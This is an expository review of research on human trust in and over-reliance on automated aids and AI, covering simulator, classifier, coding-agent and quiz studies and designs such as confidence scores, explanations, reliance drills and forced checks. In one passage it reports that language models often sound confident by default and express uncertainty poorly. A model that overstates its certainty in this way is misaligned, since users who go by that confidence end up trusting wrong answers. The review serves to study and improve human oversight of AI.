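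Trust can recover within minutes. In two driving-simulator experiments, 31 and 47 people played a game on a tablet while an automated car drove them along a motorway. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 each time the car had overtaken another. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for some of them, slowing down and stopping safely at the side of the road.

| Experiment and group | Before the malfunction | Just after | After the next overtaking manoeuvre | End of the main drive |
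| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| 1: malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| 2: malfunction, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| 2: malfunction, explained in advance | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Drivers who had no advance explanation trusted the car less after the malfunction, but their trust returned to about its earlier level after only one more successful manoeuvre. By the end of the drive, they trusted the car about as much as drivers who had seen no malfunction.

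In the first experiment, the car also asked drivers to take over when it reached its limits. Average trust fell from 5.5 to 5.3 after the first request, then returned to 5.5. A second request, after the main drive, lowered trust from 5.9 to 5.5. Trust did not recover this time, and the last rating was 5.3. The experiment ended soon afterwards, so it is unclear whether the second fall would have lasted.

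Some of the recovery was reasonable, because drivers had seen the car deal safely with a fault. But in the first experiment nobody explained what had caused the fault, so drivers couldn't tell when it might happen again, and seeing another ordinary manoeuvre did little to help them predict it.

In the second experiment, some drivers learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. Their trust hardly fell when the car malfunctioned on the main drive, though this group had only 12 people. The researchers measured general trust in the car, but a better test of the explanation would be whether drivers watched the road more closely when a white truck was ahead.

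In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied how serious a failure was and when it happened. The 364 participants saw an AI classify 14 images. Some acted as military operators looking for security risks, and others as social media moderators protecting children. For most participants, the AI raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last or one in between. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

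Average trust was 2.72 after a severe false alarm on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one in the same place. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Timing mattered less when the researchers averaged over severity, with trust at 3.11 after an error on the first image and 3.01 after an error on the last.

It is hard to tell whether late errors do more lasting damage, because participants rated their trust only once. Those who saw an error on the last image gave their rating soon afterwards, while those who saw one on the first image saw 13 correct classifications before giving theirs. The severe late error may have caused a temporary dip in trust like the one in the driving simulator. The finding that timing matters more for severe errors is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08) when Freel and colleagues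 left out the participants who had seen no errors.

They also conclude that late, severe errors reduce trust more in a military setting than in a social media one. Compared with seeing no error, such an error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military version and 0.55 in the social media version, and only the military drop was statistically significant. But with about 23 people in each group, the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

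Some participants' comments show how quickly they forgave an early error. A social media moderator who saw the AI get the first image wrong and the rest right wrote, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Thirteen successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 21%. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this tendency to forgive early errors by arranging a system's outputs so that a session ends well.

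### Can people stay careful after trust recovers?

Trust and checking don't always recover together. In the second experiment of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and carried out the repair if the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis first by opening the relevant readings one at a time.

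For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then got either 5 or 20 diagnoses right before making another mistake at the end. The other students saw the same number of correct diagnoses before the final mistake but no early failure. The table shows how many in each group of 22 followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Experience of the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
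| --- | --- | --- |
| No early failure | 6 | 3 |
| Early failure | 0 | 2 |

Overall, 20% of students who had not seen the aid fail early on followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. In the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, the early failure sharply reduced trust, which then recovered slowly. Students didn't check less as their trust recovered. Those who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed over the whole session, compared with 92% for the others.

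The result is encouraging, and it is one reason to plant failures in training. But only 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the two who did so despite seeing an early failure were both in the group with the longer run of successes. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasts or fades, and even the longer sessions took only about two hours. The conditions were also favourable, because students had practised checking diagnoses and both failures were wrong diagnoses that a known set of readings would expose. Users may not know where to look if the next failure is of a different kind.

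Opening the right readings wasn't always enough to catch the mistake either. Five of the 11 students had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had just seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In their first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had also opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

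### Programmers after a visible failure

People who work with AI agents often rely on similar routines. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several had realised only when something went wrong that they were no longer checking properly. One said that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it". The researchers then designed an experiment to test whether this alertness lasts.

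The 36 participants, who all had at least basic Python skills, used an AI coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task and code with a silent defect for another, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. For the remaining task, its code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The order of these three outcomes varied between participants, but each participant had the same order in both rounds. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

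Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so it was a poor indicator of whether they had missed one.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but what they did often couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

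Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they didn't), but some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

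The effect of a visible failure is much less clear. The table groups the silent defects by their position in the round.

| Position of the silent defect | Resolved |
| --- | --- |
| Before the visible failure | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Directly after the visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After the visible failure, with one correct task between | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success may undo the effect. The difference between 50% and 9% was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after they adjusted for how hard each task's defect was to find. But the 9% comes from only six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

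The 9% is also too low to be explained by the extra care simply wearing off. People should then have gone back to resolving about 39% of defects, as they did before the visible failure. A success straight after a failure may be especially reassuring, but it is at least as likely that these six people were unlucky or unusually poor at finding defects. Without them, the evidence for a benefit is the difference between 50% and 39%, which could easily be due to chance.

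Overall, the researchers found no difference between silent defects that came before a visible failure (39% resolved) and those that came after (40%). (The last two rows of the table add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so the breakdown seems to have left out one resolved defect.) This comparison can't rule out a benefit either, because each participant repeated the same order. Half of the "before" tasks were therefore in the second round, when participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

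Users may also draw the wrong lesson from a visible failure. When a check fails and a comment explains why, programmers learn that the agent makes mistakes, but also that the checks catch them. Like the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, they may come to expect a warning whenever something goes wrong.

Participants improved much more between rounds, resolving 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Before the second round, they saw the results for their first three solutions, and many discovered that code they had confidently handed in was wrong. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Seeing their results seems to have helped more than a failed check did, perhaps because the results covered the errors that the automatic checks had missed.

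Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant saw their results and the study had no comparison group. Some participants may have become suspicious of the experiment. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Programmers at work have less reason to suspect a trap, and they may not learn about a silent defect until long after accepting the code.

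## Do accuracy figures, confidence scores and explanations calibrate trust?

Confidence scores can help users calibrate their trust if the scores are accurate. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which cases are risky, and explanations often make people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. There is little evidence that any of the three reliably improves people's final decisions.

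Designers provide accuracy figures, confidence scores and explanations so that users don't have to discover a system's weaknesses by watching it fail. This information could bring a user's average trust closer to the system's reliability. It could also improve the resolution of that trust, so that the user trusts the system less on the cases it tends to get wrong. Neither improvement guarantees better decisions, because a user who rightly doubts the system's answer may not have a better one.

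### Stated accuracy and known limits

Telling users that the aid in the earlier examples is right in 98.6% of all cases would correct their estimate of its overall accuracy, but they would still trust it far too much in unusual cases.

People don't always act on an accuracy figure either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. After seeing its answers, they got only 49.8% of the questions right. If the AI did as well on these questions as on earlier ones, they would have done far better by accepting every answer. (The test statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.)

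Designers can also tell users what a system is bad at. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their skin-lesion experiment by giving five groups different introductions to the AI. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw examples in which the AI was confident, the third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a great deal.

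Ventura and colleagues conclude that only this disclosure of limits reliably affected calibration, but the evidence is weak. They compared people's case-by-case ratings of trust and estimated accuracy with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that learned about the limits differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. It did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning, so the warning may not have been what mattered. The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in calibration. The warning was hard to act on, because people learned that the AI was fragile but not which of its 15 predictions to doubt.

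The set of cases that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that hands-on experience matters more than an introduction. But the AI performed better on some sets than on others, which may account for much of the 31%, because the gap between trust and performance would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same trust ratings. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

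The researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, although they couldn't fit a reliable model of how it changed. Participants never found out which lesions were cancerous, so they had little to learn from. Jones and colleagues likewise found that an advisor's record affected how much people relied on the advice only when they learned the right answers.

### Confidence scores

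A confidence score is the system's estimate of the chance that a particular output is right. Because it varies from case to case, it can improve resolution in a way that a single accuracy figure can't.

The standard early test comes from Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants made a prediction, received help from an AI, and then chose its prediction or their own. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

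When people saw the AI's confidence score, they used its prediction much more often if the score was above 80%. Without the score, they used the prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. The score had the same effect on people who had to choose whether to hand over the decision before seeing the AI's prediction.

Showing the AI's confidence score did not detectably change the accuracy of participants' final decisions. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. When a low score made them doubt the AI, their own prediction was no better, and they had usually already reached the same prediction as the AI when a high score led them to accept it.

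A low confidence score is useful only to someone who can do better than the system on that case. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Someone who is right on 85% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones does best by always following the AI, and will be right 75% of the time with or without a score. Someone who is right on 70% of both kinds has the same average accuracy as the first person, but can use low scores to identify the hard cases, decide those without the AI, and be right 80% of the time overall.

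Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most informative fact, from the AI. This lowered the AI's accuracy by only one percentage point, so people had little to add. Each of the experiment's eight versions also had only nine participants, too few to rule out a modest improvement in decisions.

### Scores on unusual cases

Zhang and colleagues checked that their AI's confidence scores closely matched how often it was right. Scores can match accuracy on average and still be badly wrong on unusual cases.

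Suppose the aid from the earlier examples displays 99% confidence on routine cases and is right 99% of the time. On unusual cases, which are 1 in 100, it displays 95% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Its average confidence is then 98.96% and its actual accuracy is 98.61%, so a developer who compared only the averages would find a gap of about a third of a percentage point. A user who checks the aid's answers only when the score is below 90% would never check, and would miss all 40 errors in every 100 unusual cases.

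The same scores would be very useful to someone who knew how to read them. They are lower on unusual cases than on routine ones, so a user who checked every case below 97% would check exactly the right ones. For deciding what to check, ranking the cases correctly matters more than getting each score right. The user still needs to know what cutoff to use, and they learn little about that from a long run of routine cases.

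Another approach is to show separately how similar a case is to the system's training data. The skin-lesion AI did this by displaying a "reliability score" for each image. In one case, the AI gave a lesion 98 out of 100 for the likelihood of melanoma, but the reliability score was only 11. Someone facing an unusual case needs this kind of warning. However, every participant saw the score, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped.

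### Uncertainty in language models' answers

Language models can express uncertainty in words as well as numbers, but their wording is not always a good guide to whether they are right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, wrote that models often sounded confident by default and could not reliably express uncertainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that this is partly because developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain. Newer models are better calibrated on average, but the tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that their confidence may still be a poor guide to which results need checking.

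In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and half of those answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before answering.

| What people saw | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in their own answers | Outside checking |
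| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score for the whole answer | No increase | Lower | No reported fall |
| A score for each argument for or against the answer | No increase | Lower | Lower |
| Shading on words the model was unsure of | Higher | No reported fall | No reported fall |

(All comparisons are with people who saw no information about uncertainty.)

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words even made people agree with the AI more, although half of its answers were wrong. The shading showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, not how likely a claim was to be true. A word can have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, while a false date can have a high one. Readers may also have found the unshaded text reassuring.

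More worryingly, people who saw a score for each argument searched the web and opened links less often, apparently because they used the scores instead of checking. That is reasonable if the scores are good, but these came from the model whose answers needed checking. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept scores that were too confident on wrong answers, since real systems produce them. The experiment therefore tested responses to realistic scores, and better scores might have helped. The displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers calculated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain the different results.

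Small changes in wording can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 208 people. Participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain (5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6). Some also received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or of its verdict, but neither explanation changed their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

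### Do explanations help people spot errors?

An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, seeing one should raise that chance only to 63%. If just 30% of wrong answers come with one, the chance should rise to 82%. People who find every fluent explanation persuasive will accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

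Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in two of their three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the logic questions. Each condition had around 100 people, who learned after every question whether they were right.

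On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People working with the AI were right 89% of the time when they saw its confidence score and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

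The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5% better with an explanation than with the score alone. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the AI less.

They also tried explaining the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Highlights chosen by a person instead of an algorithm made no significant difference.

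Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people. In one, people could spot fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together about 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people accept more of its answers will improve their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise any of its errors. Zhang and colleagues tested explanations on people closer to the AI's level and found no effect on reliance or accuracy, though only nine people saw the explanations.

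Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that adding explanations to an opaque system after it is built is a flawed approach. Developers often do this by building a simpler model that imitates the system. If the simpler model matched the system completely, the system would no longer be opaque. If it doesn't, the explanation leaves something out or misdescribes what the system did, and users can't tell which.

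This argument proves less than it seems to, because a partial explanation can still be accurate about what a user needs to know. Researchers can also test an explanation, for example by changing a word it marks as important and seeing whether the system's answer changes. But Afroogh and colleagues are right that a plausible explanation is not evidence that the system worked the way it describes.

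Their evidence includes Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most offered fairly shallow or non-interactive explanations, and few offered the kind Hoffman considered most helpful, which lets users explore and adapt the system. The review shows what developers had built by 2021, but it is weaker evidence about whether better explanations could calibrate trust, or about the explanations that current language models give of their own outputs.

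Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify what systems produce and certify how well they perform, instead of explaining outputs afterwards. That would give users a better basis for trust than a persuasive explanation. Verification would help with unusual cases only if the experts tested enough of them, and a certificate might give users another reason to stop checking outputs.

### What quiz players trusted

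*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use the explanations AI agents write for their own answers. The researchers ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 agents built on models that are now old. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

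Teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% of the time after seeing the agents' answers. That was higher than the 78% they would have scored by always following the right agent when either had the answer. The study had no comparison group without scores or explanations, so the gain may have come from the answers alone.

The confidence scores seem to have helped little. When the players and the agents disagreed, choosing an answer by confidence did little better than chance. In one case, the players correctly answered "nitrogen", one agent agreed with 87% confidence, and the other answered "carbon" with 93%. Different people had built the agents, so the same score did not necessarily mean the same thing from each.

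Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of the explanations. They tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the agent was right and which of two explanations the players chose.

| Feature | What it predicted | Accuracy of the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the question | Whether the agent was right | 76% |
| Coherent reasoning | Whether the agent was right | 72% |
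| Quotation marks | Which explanation players chose | 70% |
| Similarity to the question's wording | Which explanation players chose | 66% |

Players seem to have relied on superficial features. Only one feature, citing specific clues from the question, ranked highly as a predictor of both right answers and players' choices.

The contrast may be exaggerated, because GPT-4o rated the explanations for understanding and coherence. If it could answer a question correctly, it may have given higher ratings to explanations that reached that answer, which players who didn't know the answer couldn't do. The players' choices also don't show that quotation marks caused their trust, since explanations with quotations may have differed in other ways.

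Gor and colleagues report that under-reliance (3.9%) was more common than over-reliance (1.7%). The two rates are calculated from different sets of cases. Under-reliance is possible only when the team is wrong at first and an agent has provided the right answer, and over-reliance is possible only when the team is right at first and an agent is wrong.

| Situation | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
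| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases counted | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| The two agents agreed | 0.7% of 417 | 0% of 421 |
| The two agents disagreed | 6.2% of 581 | 4.5% of 245 |

The 1.7% is lower partly because its base includes cases in which nothing could have misled the team. In most of the 421 cases where the agents agreed, they must have agreed on the team's own right answer, since neither agent supported that answer in only 62 of the 666 cases. Leaving out the 421 raises over-reliance to 4.5%, slightly more than the overall rate of under-reliance. So the figures don't establish that these players were too sceptical. (The two bases also add up to 1,664, although the paper counts only 1,440 answers and no answer should be in both, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

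About half of the under-reliance came from just 31 cases in which one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. Teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of those cases. A second opinion that agrees with a mistake can therefore entrench it.

The players did get better at using the agents. When the agents disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Players also learned which agents to choose as teammates by watching them play, without being given accuracy figures. Unlike the people judging skin lesions, they could see when an agent was wrong.

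### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

People whose trust is well calibrated may not perform much better. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, varied an aid's reliability between 80% and 95% and found that calibration had little to do with task performance or how many of the aid's failures people caught.

People with perfectly calibrated trust may still lack the time or skill to correct an error. They may also be calibrated only on average, and so not know which cases to check.

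Miscalibrated trust also matters only when it changes what the user does. Suppose two users check the aid whenever they think it has less than a 90% chance of being right. The first expects it to be right on 80% of unusual cases, when it is actually right on 60%. This user's trust is 20 points too high, but they still check every unusual case. The second expects 91% when the actual figure is 89%. This user's trust is only 2 points too high, but they don't check when they should. A score that measures the size of the gap would rank the second user far above the first.

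Sometimes more trust is better. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a system that was right 95% of the time. Those who trusted the system more, relative to their confidence in themselves, improved more with its help. On average they still did worse than the system alone, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all its answers. That would not be true of a system whose errors people could mostly recognise and correct.

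Calibrating trust is therefore a rather indirect way to improve decisions. To judge whether a score, warning or explanation works, researchers should count how many of the aid's wrong answers people catch and how many of its right ones they reject, separately for routine and unusual cases. A display that got people to check the 100 unusual cases in every 10,000 would be a success even if a questionnaire showed no change in their overall trust.

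## Can training, forced checks or a new division of work keep people alert?

Training, forced checks and a new division of work can keep people alert to some extent. In experiments, people have checked an automated system more after practising with its failures, seeing a pointed warning or doing the job by hand for a few minutes. But these experiments followed people for two hours at most, and the benefit often applied to only one kind of error. Employers can also rearrange the work so that people focus where their attention is most useful, which seems to have helped in a large trial of breast-cancer screening.

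### Practising with failures

People who have seen a system fail check it more than people who have only been told that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared these two groups among 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft simulation like the one Manzey and colleagues used, with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs.

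The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, half of the students worked through ten faults that the aid handled perfectly. For the other half, the aid missed two of the ten, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

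| Failure of the aid | Students who made the error: warned only | Students who made the error: trained on missed alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alarm, fault 10 | 80% | 18% |
| No alarm, fault 13 | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis, fault 14 | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

(The percentages imply that the comparison left out two or three of the students who had only been warned.)

While the aid was reporting no faults, the trained students looked at about a third more readings than the others. This extra checking showed no sign of fading over the first nine faults, but the test took place on the same day as the training.

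By fault 13 the other students had caught up, probably because most of them had just missed a fault. Students can safely learn this way in a simulator, but in a real spacecraft the first fault they miss might cause damage.

The training did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. Students in both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading that could have shown it was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students practised with wrong diagnoses instead. Those students verified diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing.

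The students distrusted the function that had failed but kept trusting the other, a pattern Lee and See call functional specificity. This is usually good, but it limits what training can do about the reliability trap. Trainers can rehearse only the failures they have thought of, and the next one may look quite different, as the GPS failure on the *Royal Majesty* did.

Training also takes time. Each student attended two four-hour sessions. The first taught them to find and manage faults by hand, because without that skill, looking at more readings would have helped them little.

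### Reliance drills

After training ends, the system's good record starts to build up again. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations test people during their ordinary work by secretly putting mistakes into an AI's advice and seeing who notices. The closest existing practice is the phishing test, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails.

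The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. In about one email in a thousand, the AI would deliberately include a small but medically important error. If the doctor tried to send the email, the system would block it and point out the mistake. Doctors who repeatedly missed errors could be sent on a training course. Such errors are easy to produce, since a short instruction was enough to make GPT-4o mini give a wrong diagnosis with a plausible explanation. However, the errors a model makes on request may not resemble the ones it makes by accident.

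At that rate, drills would reveal little about any one doctor. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails on each of 240 working days would meet about 12 drills a year. Even if the doctor caught all 12, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such errors they miss would be 22%. A hospital with 100 doctors would get about 1,200 results a year, enough to show whether the staff as a whole were becoming less careful.

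Hunter and colleagues discuss several objections to these drills. A planted error might go unnoticed and hurt someone, so they would let some doctors suspend drills and would never run them in live nuclear command systems. Staff might also become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They propose debriefing people after each drill to address most of these problems.

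Failing a drill also doesn't prove over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice when the person would have done better alone. But a doctor who sensibly checks one routine email in five will fail about 80% of drills on routine emails. Moray and Inagaki raised this objection to counting missed failures. A drill can estimate how many errors get through, but the organisation has to decide how many are acceptable.

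Nobody seems to have shown yet that drills make people more careful. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions alone, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback, but report no results. The spacecraft experiment suggests drills would help with the kinds of error they include, but gives some reason to doubt they would help with other kinds.

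### Making people think first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which means measures that make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several, such as requiring people to record their own view before they see the AI's, ask for its answer instead of getting it automatically, or say what evidence would change their mind.

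In the best-known test, from 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried three forcing designs on 199 people. People using these designs followed wrong AI suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

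Newer experiments with language models suggest that people still over-rely on AI a lot despite these measures. Jones and colleagues had participants answer each question before they got the AI's response, yet many still gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of. The study didn't include a comparison group that hadn't answered first, so committing to an answer may have helped a little, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent over-reliance.

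When Marcoccia and colleagues tested people on film questions, participants had to request the AI's answer in the third experiment but saw it automatically in the fourth. Comparing the two gives a rough test of whether making people ask for the answer helps. The share of correct answers was only 2 to 4 percentage points higher when people had to ask, though other differences between the experiments could have hidden a larger benefit.

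A compulsory check also has to be able to expose the error. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had to run automatic checks, but the silent defects always passed them. Even the right check can fail if people look without taking in what they see, as some students in the spacecraft simulations did.

Forced checks tend to become less effective when they come too often. Many AI agents ask the user to approve each action, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click without paying much attention. Some turn the requests off, as experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent often did.

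### Prompts for people who rely too much

Interrupting people only when they seem to rely on the system too much might avoid this fatigue. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested the idea in an online drone simulator. Participants flew the drone along a road to look for potholes. At each stop they could let the drone judge the image or judge it themselves.

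The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six inspections a thunderstorm began, and its accuracy fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drop. For most participants, the program gave a cue if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it in at least one of the previous two inspections. Different groups saw a warning sign, heard a falling tone, saw a drone with cartoon eyes, or read the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

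| Cue | Judged by hand, good weather | Judged by hand, storm | Correct, storm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without a cue mostly kept using the drone, despite the thunder, the poor visibility and the indicator. The written message most clearly increased manual inspection. The other cues also seemed to increase it, but none of those groups differed significantly from the group without a cue.

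The differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant, and the groups had only 18 to 29 people each because 78 of the 194 participants steered the drone off course and ran out of time. The 12-point gain with the written message is still believable, because people who judged images by hand during the storm were right about 88% of the time. Raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should therefore improve accuracy by about 16 points.

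The experiment doesn't show whether people had learned to judge the drone better or were just obeying the cues. Adding some false cues would help separate the two, since someone thinking about the weather should ignore a warning on a clear day. The session also lasted no more than eight and a half minutes, and the cues stayed active until the end.

A bigger obstacle outside the laboratory is that the program has to detect when the person would do better than the machine. Okamura and Yamada could do this because they had set the drone's accuracy themselves. They suggest estimating accuracy from the system's sensors and trial runs. That could work for fog or a failing camera, but it would miss a silent error in a case that the system also classifies as routine. A system that can detect when it has become worse than its user could also stop offering an answer.

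### Handing the task back

In the flight-simulator experiments of the early 1990s, people who supervised a consistent automated system caught few of its failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried returning the automated task to people temporarily. Participants steered, managed fuel and supervised automated engine monitoring over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group monitored the engine without automation for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did the same. The automation stayed on throughout for the remaining participants.

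Everyone was poor at catching the automation's failures for the first 40 minutes. In the later blocks of the experiment, which covered about 40 minutes, both groups that had taken the task back from the automation caught significantly more failures than the people who had used automation throughout.

Manual work took up only ten minutes of the 90-minute experiment, although it added to the workload of people who already had two other tasks. This is a much smaller share of the work than people would need to do by hand to keep a skill, according to Singh and colleagues' model, but restoring attention for the next half-hour is an easier goal. Parasuraman and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit would last until the next day or whether people would need another turn every hour.

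Handing the job back only to people who are doing badly causes fewer interruptions. But an employer would first need to find out who they are, and if failures are rare, that would probably mean deliberately introducing some.

### How much should the machine decide?

Designers can permanently give the automation a smaller part of the job instead of switching it on and off. An aid can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. In a hospital, it might draw attention to a patient's symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump.

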